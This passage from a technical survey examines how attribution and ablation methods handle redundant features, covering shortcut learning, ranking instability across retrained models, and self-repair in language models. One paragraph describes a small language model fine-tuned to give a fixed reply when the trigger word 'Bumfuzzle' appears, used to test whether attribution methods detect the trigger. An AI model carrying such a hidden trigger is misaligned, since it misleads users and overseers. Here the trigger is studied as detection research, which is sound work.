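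This test contains surplus evidence, but it does not directly test redundant features because no pixel is a copy of another. If a colour leads each rival by ten pixels, its probability is above 0.999, and removing one of its pixels barely changes that. The pixel still gets full credit in the answer key because it adds 1 to the colour's total. Zhang and colleagues applied occlusion to the totals, which avoids this saturation, but applied integrated gradients to the probabilities.

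They also used the network to check three tests based on removing features. They ranked eight attribution methods by the answer key and by each test, then calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Test | With unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the highest-scored pixels to a blank image | 0.02 | 0.42 |
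| Deletion: remove the highest-scored pixels | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N: remove random groups and compare with their total scores | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Off-distribution inputs therefore account for only part of the disagreement. The insertion test agreed poorly with the answer key even when unfamiliar colours had no effect.

### Small networks for single behaviours

Lee and colleagues also hand-built networks for other simple behaviours in XAI-Units, the 2025 benchmark that supplied the earlier results for AND and OR. These include a cancellation test, where a switch can cancel another feature's effect, and an interaction test, where a switch changes another feature's weight. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same task as each hand-built network.

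The table gives the average squared error against their reference scores, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained ones.

| Method | OR | AND | Cancellation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0.034 | 0, 0.044 | 0.175, 0.060 | 0, 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0, 0.033 | 0, 0.045 | 0.175, 0.061 | 0, 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 3.287, 0.066 | 0.094, 0.066 | 0.175, 0.108 | 0, 0.124 |
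| Shapley sampling | 0.010, 0.034 | 0.010, 0.045 | 0.055, 0.068 | 0.073, 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.064, 0.063 | 0.064, 0.072 | 0.179, 0.253 | 0.099, 0.104 |

None of these tests is designed around redundant inputs. OR comes closest, because any one true feature is enough for the output to be true. But when all the features are on, the reference scores for OR and AND are the same.

Even when a model's mechanism is known, researchers still have to choose how to turn it into reference scores. Suppose a feature would raise the output by 1, but a switch cancels it. Lee and colleagues remove the switch first and then the feature, so their reference scores are −1 for the switch and 1 for the feature. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives −0.5 and 0.5, so even an exact Shapley calculation would count as partly wrong against their reference scores.

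The interaction test has the same problem. If a switch raises a feature's weight from 1 to 3 and the feature equals 1, the reference attributions are 3 for the feature and 0 for the switch, while the Shapley values are 2 and 1. Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 may therefore be due more to this difference in dividing credit than to any failure to detect the interaction.

Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, a network needed the shape for high accuracy, as in the design by Zhou and colleagues. Integrated gradients then placed 95% of a convolutional network's attribution on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the two were partly redundant, and the share fell to 53%. Nobody knows how much the network should rely on the background in this second case,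 so 53% could be accurate or badly wrong.

They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". On the version they trained most aggressively, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00 at identifying the trigger. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. On a version that kept more of its general ability, no method scored above 0.08. The prompts contain one trigger word and no substitute for it, which is the easiest case for removing one word at a time.

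### How far hand-built networks speak for trained ones

A failure on a hand-built network can refute the claim that a method works on every network of that kind. Zhang and colleagues designed their test to find such failures, and say that passing it does not prove a method reliable. A failure is harder to interpret when the concern is only trained networks, because training might never produce the weights that caused it.

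For OR, the error of gradient times input was 3.287 on the hand-built network but only 0.066 on the trained ones, even though the trained networks computed OR almost perfectly. Both kinds of network give nearly the same outputs for true and false inputs, but their slopes at those inputs differ, and gradient times input depends on the slopes.

The methods can also rank differently on hand-built and trained networks. On the hand-built cancellation network, Shapley sampling had a much lower error than integrated gradients, but on the trained networks integrated gradients did slightly better. Lee and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that their hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in units whose gradients fall to zero, while a trained network spreads it over many units.

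Higher errors on trained networks are also hard to interpret, because the reference scores come from the intended function and a trained network may compute something else, especially on inputs that the task leaves undetermined. When the error of integrated gradients on OR rises from 0 to 0.034, the method may have become less accurate, or the network may differ from the intended function at input values between true and false.

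Zhou and colleagues trained networks that are closer to those people use. They recommend doing a similar check before explaining any real model, by training networks that must use a known feature and seeing whether the planned method finds it. This would catch a method that misses watermarks, but it would not show whether the method can tell which of two redundant features a network uses, because the check ensures that the network uses one feature by making the other uninformative.

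A direct test would keep both features informative and use a network known to ignore one of them. We could build model A by hand, give it data in which the mark and the lung signs always agree, and check whether an attribution method gives the lung signs a score of zero. Interventional Shapley values would pass this test, but conditional ones would fail. We could test more complicated mechanisms with networks compiled from short programs, and learned mechanisms with benchmarks in which networks are retrained on more strongly correlated features. But we would first have to find out which feature a trained network uses by testing it on inputs where the features disagree.

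## Comparing models trained on the same data

Testing a trained network on inputs where the features disagree shows only which feature that particular network relies on. If a hospital retrains its network on the same X-rays with different random starting weights, the new network may rely on a different feature and be just as accurate. This is the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some tolerance of the lowest possible error.

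Redundancy enlarges this set because a model can move weight from one feature to another with little increase in error. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the correct answer equals x1. A linear model that moves a weight of t from x1 to x2 computes (1 − t)·x1 + t·x2. Its error on each example is t·(x2 − x1), so its average squared error is 2t²(1 − ρ). The table shows which weights on x1 keep this average within 0.01.

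| Correlation between the features | Lowest weight on x1 | Highest weight on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.999 | −1.24 | 3.24 |

When the features are independent, the data determine the weights almost exactly. At a correlation of 0.999, the set of weights within the error tolerance includes those of models A, B, C and F. More training examples can justify a smaller tolerance, which narrows the range, but at a correlation of exactly 1, every value of t gives zero error.

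### Predictive features and available features

The Rashomon set contains the models that fit the data well, but training may favour some of them over others. For example, the AttributionLab network relied on the objects at the edge of the image, although the central objects predicted the label equally well.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that affect which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that was no more predictive. They multiplied each feature by an amplification factor and spread it across 100 input values. A larger factor makes a feature more prominent without adding information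 about the label.

The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a 30 × 30 grid of feature values, which included many combinations where the two features indicated different labels. They measured a network's reliance on the shortcut by comparing how closely its decisions followed each feature. They then subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent. The difference, called shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1.

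When the core feature and the shortcut were both 90% predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network that Hermann and colleagues illustrate had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias increased with the number of layers in tests where the shortcut was 85% predictive and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. It was also larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in those with only linear units.

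The size of an object had a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, they made the background increasingly predictive of the type of bird. The network's accuracy on birds with a conflicting background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background.

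They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a is a feature's amplification and its average value is μ in one class and −μ in the other, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature has about 1.24 times the amplification of the other. A linear network has no such bias. The proof assumes that examples vary little within each class and approximates the ReLU calculation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

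Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study shortcuts that arise because most training examples share them. They analyse a linear network trained on clusters of examples whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. After training, the weight given to a cluster's direction has size

π·m / (v + π·m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose a cluster with the shortcut has 45% of the examples, a cluster without it has 5%, and m = 1 for both. With v = 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With v = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Common patterns therefore have much more influence when examples vary a lot within each cluster.

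This result is compatible with the finding that linear networks are unbiased. The weights in the formula are those of the best linear predictor for the data, which depends on how common each cluster is. Amplification adds no information, and the best linear predictor compensates for it. Lim and colleagues also report that in real images, shortcut features were less predictive than core features but more available by their measure, which is based on the patterns a network learns fastest.

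These results give some reason to suspect that an X-ray network will use the hospital as a shortcut, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray contain enough information to identify the hospital. Availability affects which features networks tend to use, but investigators still have to test the particular network they are studying.

### Ten networks for the same map

In their sea surface temperature benchmark, Mamalakis and colleagues assume that a network that closely reproduces a known function has also learned how much each point on the map contributes. Geoscientists tested whether this assumption holds when points are more strongly correlated.

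Their artificial maps have 460 ocean points. They started with the correlations observed in real temperatures and progressively strengthened them to produce nine versions of the data. For each version, they created a function in which each point's contribution is known and trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They repeated this with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million training examples, training 360 networks in all. They then computed attributions with gradient times input and SHAP, and measured how well each network's attribution map correlated with the known contributions and with the other networks' maps.

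With 1,000 examples, stronger correlations did not reduce the maps' average match with the known contributions. The average improved at first, probably because the task became easier. But the match varied more between maps, with a sharp increase in variation at the sixth of the nine versions, so more maps matched poorly. With a million examples, the maps matched closely at every level of correlation. This agrees with the calculation above, where a smaller tolerance narrows the range of weights as long as the correlation is imperfect.

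The geoscientists conclude that the attributions varied mainly because the networks had learned different patterns. Their best evidence is a test in which they changed points on the map and checked whether each network's output changed as its own scores predicted. The match between predicted and actual changes did not get worse as the correlations increased. The scores seem to have remained about as accurate for each network, even when they diverged from the contributions in the original function.

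They also scored square blocks of points in two ways, by applying SHAP to whole blocks and by adding up the SHAP scores of the individual points. The results were almost identical, which they take as further evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate. This evidence is weaker, because the two ways of scoring a group can differ only if the model combines features inside the group with features outside it. For each of the six hospital models, for example, the baseline Shapley scores of the mark and the lung signs add up to 1, and a merged feature would also score 1. The near-identical results may therefore mean only that the networks, like the original function, mostly added up separate contributions.

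Scoring blocks made the attributions more consistent. Moving from single points to 2 × 2 blocks substantially improved the match with the known contributions, especially in the more correlated data. The networks had apparently divided their weights differently among neighbouring points. However, a block score doesn't show which point a network used, and square blocks can't group correlated points on opposite sides of an ocean. Grouping the mark with the lung signs would make the hospital models' scores consistent only by hiding the differences between the models, since all six would score 1.

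Networks that agreed more with one another also tended to agree more with the known contributions. The geoscientists therefore suggest retraining as a check when the correct contributions are unknown. Disagreement is a sign that the networks may have learned different functions, but agreement is less informative because all ten networks could tend to use the most available feature.

### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

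In a preprint from May 2026, three independent researchers prove that no single ranking of features can suit every retrained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

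"Complete" here describes a ranking, whereas in the theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues it describes scores that add up to a difference in output.

The proof assumes that two models give some pair of features scores in opposite orders. For example, model A gives the mark a score of 1 and the lung signs a score of 0, and model B gives the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature first. If it puts the mark first, a stable ranking must do the same for model B, but a ranking faithful to B must put the lung signs first. Putting the lung signs first leads to the same contradiction with model A, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

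Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The core theorem needs only the assumption about opposite orders, while some of their numerical results rely on up to 16 further axioms. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe trained models. It also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

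They argue that when two features are interchangeable in the data, some models will inevitably rank them in opposite orders, because swapping the features in any model gives another model with the same accuracy and the scores reversed. Correlation alone is not enough to make rankings unstable. In a data set of 32,581 loans, they found three groups of correlated features but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

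In this theorem, a ranking is "faithful" if it agrees with the attribution scores, even if those scores describe the model incorrectly. Conditional Shapley values, for example, are equal for the two features in all six hospital models, so any fixed ranking counts as faithful, stable and complete. The conflict disappears because the scores do not distinguish the models. The same would happen under the earlier proposal that redundant features should always receive equal scores.

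### How often rankings change after retraining

Most of the experiments by Caraker and colleagues use gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. When two features are correlated, the first tree may use either. Once it has used one, the other has less to add, so a small random difference at the start can affect the final scores. A random forest trains its trees independently, so each tree can start with a different feature and the differences tend to average out.

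Their formula correctly predicts which feature a boosted model will use more often, but it greatly overstates the difference. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the model will use the first feature 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Researchers surveyed 77 public data sets to find out how common unstable rankings are. They trained 20 boosted models on each data set, computed SHAP scores for the same examples, and looked for pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of its models. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

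These are the researchers' own figures, and their introduction overstates them by claiming that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the data sets. The survey counts a change in any correlated pair, even if both features barely matter. Larger data sets are therefore more likely to count as unstable, since they have more pairs.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models will often miss an unstable pair. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of being flagged. But the survey could also overestimate the problem, because a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being flagged by mistake. If a data set had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%.

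In a data set of breast tumour measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei are correlated at 0.98. Across 50 boosted models, their order in the attribution ranking changed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Neural networks varied even more on the same data. Of the 435 feature pairs, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for the boosted models. To see how much of this instability came from the attribution method, Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and ran KernelSHAP 20 times, each time drawing a new sample of background examples to fill in missing features.

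| What varied | Unstable pairs | Changes in order of perimeter and area |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50, same network | 47 (11%) | 0% |
| Background sample of 200, same network | 18 (4%) | 0% |
| 20 retrained networks | 380 (87%) | 40% |

Noise in KernelSHAP therefore explains only a small part of the variation. But the rest may not come entirely from the networks, because in the main experiments each new random seed also changed the train-test split. Keeping the split fixed for the boosted models reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. The researchers don't report the same check for the neural networks.

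### Averaging scores over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which retrains the model many times and averages each feature's SHAP scores, ignoring their signs. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the rate at which correlated features changed order fell from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages over 25 models.

The number of models needed depends on how different the features are. Suppose the gap between two features' scores has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across retrained models. The probability that an average over M models puts them in the wrong order is approximately

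Φ(−Δ√M / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For tumour perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so reducing this probability to 5% takes about 120 models. The reported rate of changes was still 29.8% with averages of 25 models and fell to 0% with averages of 50. But the researchers had only 50 models for this test, which allow only one average of 50, so the zero is probably not evidence that the ranking had settled.

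If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ = 0 and the probability stays at 50% for any number of models. Averaging then gives the features similar scores, but almost never an exact tie. Caraker and colleagues therefore add a statistical test, which treats the features as tied if their average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. This makes the ranking more stable but leaves tied features unordered.

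Averaging scores across retrained models can also produce scores that describe none of them. Suppose half the models are like A and half are like B. Their average scores are 0.5 for the mark and 0.5 for the lung signs, which are the scores of model C. If the hospital uses model A, removing the mark from a patient with both features lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the average score would suggest a drop to 0.5. The original scores of 1 and 0 were right for model A, and 0 and 1 were right for model B, so a change in scores after retraining is not necessarily an error.

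Average attributions across models can help show which features a training procedure tends to use, or whether a published ranking is likely to hold after retraining. They don't show which features are most informative about the disease, because every model may favour the more available one. They also don't show which features a particular deployed model uses.

Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender by training 25 models on loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender consulted. Averaging across the models produced one consistent reason for each applicant. In a related case study, the researchers call an averaged ranking "a defensible explanation" for regulators. But if a single model refused the applicant, the average may give a reason that model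 didn't use. Elsewhere, they recommend reporting the deployed model's own scores, with a warning about instability, for debugging.

Averaged attribution scores can describe a deployed system if the lender also averages the models' outputs. The average of models A and B is model C, and C's baseline Shapley values are the average of A's and B's. More generally, the scores of any linear combination of models are the same combination of the individual models' scores, as long as the scores keep their signs and use the same baseline. DASH ignores the signs, so its averages may not match the combined model's scores.

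### Separating model variation from attribution noise

These experiments suggest a procedure for finding out why scores differ between training runs:

1. Choose a fixed set of examples to explain, and use the same baseline and attribution settings throughout.
2. Score one unchanged model several times with different random seeds for the attribution method. Any variation is noise. If there is too much, use more samples. The geoscientists found that SHAP scores were unstable with 1,000 or 5,000 model evaluations per map but stable with 10,000.
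3. Retrain the model on the same data, changing only the training seed, and keep the models with similar accuracy. Score each one several times. To study the effect of new data, change the training examples in a separate experiment.
4. Compare the variation between models with the variation between repeated scores for the same model.
5. Test the models on inputs where the redundant features disagree, and remove the features separately and together.

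For the fourth step, suppose we score each model R times. The variance caused by differences between models is approximately

variance of the models' average scores − (average variance within a model / R).

For example, if the average scores have a variance of 0.04 across models, repeated scores for one model have a variance of 0.05, and R = 5, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.05/5 = 0.03. About three quarters of the variance in the average scores comes from differences between the models. With only a few models, this estimate is rough and can be negative.

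The last step is necessary because a method can be consistent and still wrong, as conditional Shapley values are for models A and B. Two networks can also compute the same function but receive different scores, as the two networks for model D did under the positive rule of LRP. Retraining could produce either network, and repeating the attribution on that network would give the same scores each time.

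If the models' outputs differ when the redundant features disagree, the models have learned different functions, and the investigator can check whether the attribution scores reflect that difference. If the outputs match on every combination tested but the scores differ, the cause may be a difference in the models' outputs on untested inputs or in their internal steps.

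## Redundancy inside the network

When two networks give the same output for every combination of features, an investigator needs experiments inside the networks to tell their mechanisms apart.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in a text, and each component reads from the list and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while neurons, in layers called MLPs, work on one position at a time. A network can also spread information over many of these numbers, so researchers study directions, which are fixed patterns across the list.

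Researchers can ablate a network's components as well as its input features, but redundancy causes the same problem. Removing one component may change nothing if another can replace it.

### Two networks that compute model D

Model D outputs 1 if a patient has the hospital mark, the lung signs or both. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two internal units. In both networks, A1 copies the mark, but A2 does different things:

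- In the overdetermination network, A2 copies the lung signs, and the output is min(1, A1 + A2). The causal graph is mark → A1 → output ← A2 ← lung signs.
- In the preemption network, A2 = ReLU(lung signs − A1), and the output is A1 + A2. The graph has the same arrows plus one from A1 to A2, because an active A1 keeps A2 at zero.

The table shows what happens for a patient with both features.

| | Overdetermination | Preemption |
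|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 in the intact network | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Output without A1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output without A2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |
| Output without A1, with A2 held at its original value | 1 | 0 |

The two networks produce the same outputs as each other whether the units are removed separately or together, but they differ in what A2 does. In the preemption network, A2 is inactive until A1 is removed, and then it takes over. Holding A2 at zero while removing A1 prevents the takeover. Halpern similarly held fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

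The last row gives the direct effect of A1, which is the change in output when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the other components' responses. A1 has a total effect of zero in both networks, but its direct effect is 1 in the preemption network.

### Why single ablations miss causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on network internals has this problem because it relies on the but-for test of causation. Most methods change one component at a time and count it as a cause only if the output changes, so they miss both units in the overdetermination network. Mueller expects such cases because many neurons in a layer act at the same time, and some probably have similar effects on a later component. If that component is already near its maximum, removing one input barely changes it.

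Mueller says that in preemption, single ablations find the active cause but not the backup, which shows up only once the active cause is gone. This holds if the backup compensates only partially. In the preemption network above, A2 compensates fully, so single ablations miss A1 as well.

Mueller argues that missing a few components in exchange for a faster search could bias the results, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Effects in real networks are continuous, and even a redundant component usually has a small one, but many methods discard such components because they keep only those whose effect exceeds a threshold.

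Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption. When several components promote the same answer, their effects often add up, which makes each one detectable by itself.

Causal dependence is also not always transitive. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect an important intermediate step without affecting the final output.

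Mueller shows why this matters with Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier analysis had found an internal direction that helps the model continue numbered lists, but it had found nothing that fed into that direction. Mueller measured effects on the direction instead of on the output and found a chain in which early layers detected particular numbers, later layers detected lists of numbers, and layers after those detected increasing sequences.

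### Noising and denoising

Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many. Running the test in both directions takes less computation, and requires a normal input and a corrupted version of it that leads to a different answer.

- Noising starts from the normal run and replaces one component's value with its value from the corrupted run. A large change suggests that the normal output needs the component.
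- Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one component's normal value. A large change suggests that the component is enough to bring back the normal behaviour.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out what each arrangement finds for three ways of combining components, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They built a tiny transformer in which A1 and A2 each output 1 and a final unit combines their outputs. The AND version computes ReLU(A1 + A2 − 1), like model E. The OR version computes 1 − ReLU(1 − A1 − A2), which is the absence network for model D. The ADDER version adds the two values, with A2's output increased to 1.5. Corrupted values are zero.

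| Gate | Normal run | Noising A1 | Noising A2 | Corrupted run | Denoising A1 | Denoising A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the AND gate, noising either component changes the output from 1 to 0, but denoising either one leaves it at 0, so only noising identifies the two components. For the OR gate, only denoising identifies them. Noising and denoising each identify both components of the ADDER gate.

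Like backward selection on input features, a greedy search that uses noising keeps only one component of the OR gate, and the search order determines which one.

Denoising can miss the backup in the preemption network. Suppose the corrupted input is a patient with neither feature. Restoring A1 brings the output back to 1, but restoring A2 does nothing, because its value for the original patient was zero. To find the backup, we have to test a patient who has only the lung signs or force A2 to a high value, which Mueller recommends as a complement to ablation.

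Noising and denoising can also both fail. If a unit needs at least two of three components, as in the earlier "at least two" model, noising or denoising one component at a time detects none of them. They can be detected only by changing two at once.

### What the combined search found

Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in searches for circuits, the subsets of a network's connections that carry out a particular task. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. In one, indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They tested three search methods (a greedy search, a gradient-based estimate and a learned mask) on circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

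A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted. It is complete if the rest of the network cannot do the task without it. A circuit that contains only one of two redundant routes can be faithful but not complete.

The combined searches did better on completeness. Removing their circuits damaged performance more than removing same-sized circuits found by noising alone. The difference was largest for the gradient-based estimate, which cannot detect either component of an OR gate by noising. The combined searches' results also varied less with the random seed. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted how many connections differed between them. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, the average difference was larger with noising alone than with the combined searches, by about 22 connections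 for the greedy search and 90 for the learned mask.

The combined searches found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as faithfully as those found by noising alone, while circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful. We would expect this if noising already finds one route through each OR gate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result makes their contribution mostly theoretical.

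The combination also labels each connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same known function, while AND connections usually joined heads with different functions. This is good evidence that the OR labels identify interchangeable parts, because earlier research on the same task had already identified the heads' functions.

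Their other check is less independent. It found that removing a single OR connection had little effect, but a connection gets the OR label partly because noising it had little effect. The labels also depend on the two circuits having similar sizes, since a noising circuit that is too large makes ADDER connections look like AND connections. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains.

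### Components that compensate for an ablation

In 2022, Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contribute more to the answer when the main heads are missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how each later layer's direct effect changed on the logit of the model's preferred next word. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities.)

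In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backup components. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation for these backups, although Wang and colleagues had suspected it.

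Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

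Self-repair appeared in many later layers, but it was often incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely. One of the two partial explanations they identified is that a small, changing set of neurons normally cancels part of the head's output and cancels less once the head is removed.

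The other is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides its list of numbers by a factor S that is proportional to the list's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the list, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

For example, if the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

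### Counterweights that exist before the ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a simpler account, in which the compensating components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and the ablation removes what they were opposing rather than switching them on.

A single ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore gradually varied the strength of a component's signal. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and each model answered 478 to 598 of these pairs correctly. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in score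 between the right and wrong verdicts.

They then set the core's value to

a(λ) = m + (λ/2) × (a − a′),

where a is the core's value on the statement, a′ is its value on the partner, and m is the average of the two. The dose λ is 1 in the normal model. At λ = 0 the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner.

At each dose, they measured how much a later direction contributed to the correct verdict by replacing its value with the one from the partner statement. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

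E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant that doesn't depend on the core and γ is the slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. One counterweight in Gemma went from lowering the verdict score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

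Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Doses that the researchers left out of the fit give better evidence that the response is a straight line, since a nonzero slope alone does not show this. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

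The Mary and John task in GPT-2 small gave similar results. Seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. In the four larger models, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. This need not conflict with the earlier estimate of 30%, because reversing a neuron's signal may not shrink the list of numbers as deleting a head does.

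The slopes were also larger for directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, this alignment correlated about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the normal model as with its slope, so it is weaker evidence that the weights determine the coupling itself.

### How to read a small ablation effect

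Suppose a core neuron adds 1 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 0.3. Removing the core neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the score falls by only 0.7. Anyone who expected a fall of 1 would infer that the network had repaired 0.3 of the damage. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, that inference is wrong, because the core neuron's net effect was already 0.7 before the removal.

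A silent backup that adds 0.3 after the ablation would also limit the fall to 0.7. To distinguish it from a counterweight, we have to measure the other component in the intact model, where a counterweight lowers the score and a silent backup contributes nothing.

The straight line is not enough to decide this. In the preemption network, when a patient has both features and the partner has neither, A2 contributes 0.5 − 0.5λ. This is a perfectly straight line with a negative slope, even though A2 is a textbook backup. Ahmad and colleagues describe their directions as either inactive or opposing in the normal model. Their account fits the opposing directions better than the idea of an emergency response does, but "backup" seems an equally good description of the inactive ones.

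Their dose scale also shows that common ablations change the signal by different amounts. Suppose the core's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the core to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full reversal. On the false statement it gives a dose of 2, which doubles the normal signal. Setting the core to 2 gives a dose of 0 on both statements. If the two values were 2.1 and 1.9, setting the core to zero would give a dose of −20 on the true statement. Replacing the core's value with one from a random prompt may remove its signal, reverse it or leave it unchanged, depending on the prompt, so a small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions.

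The evidence for counterweights is narrow. The larger models did only one task, which had a one-word answer, and the response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1, then levels off. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. Their claim that self-repair in general has a single explanation goes beyond these experiments. A small ablation effect could still mean that the model doesn't use the component, that another component does the same job, or that a counterweight offsets it.

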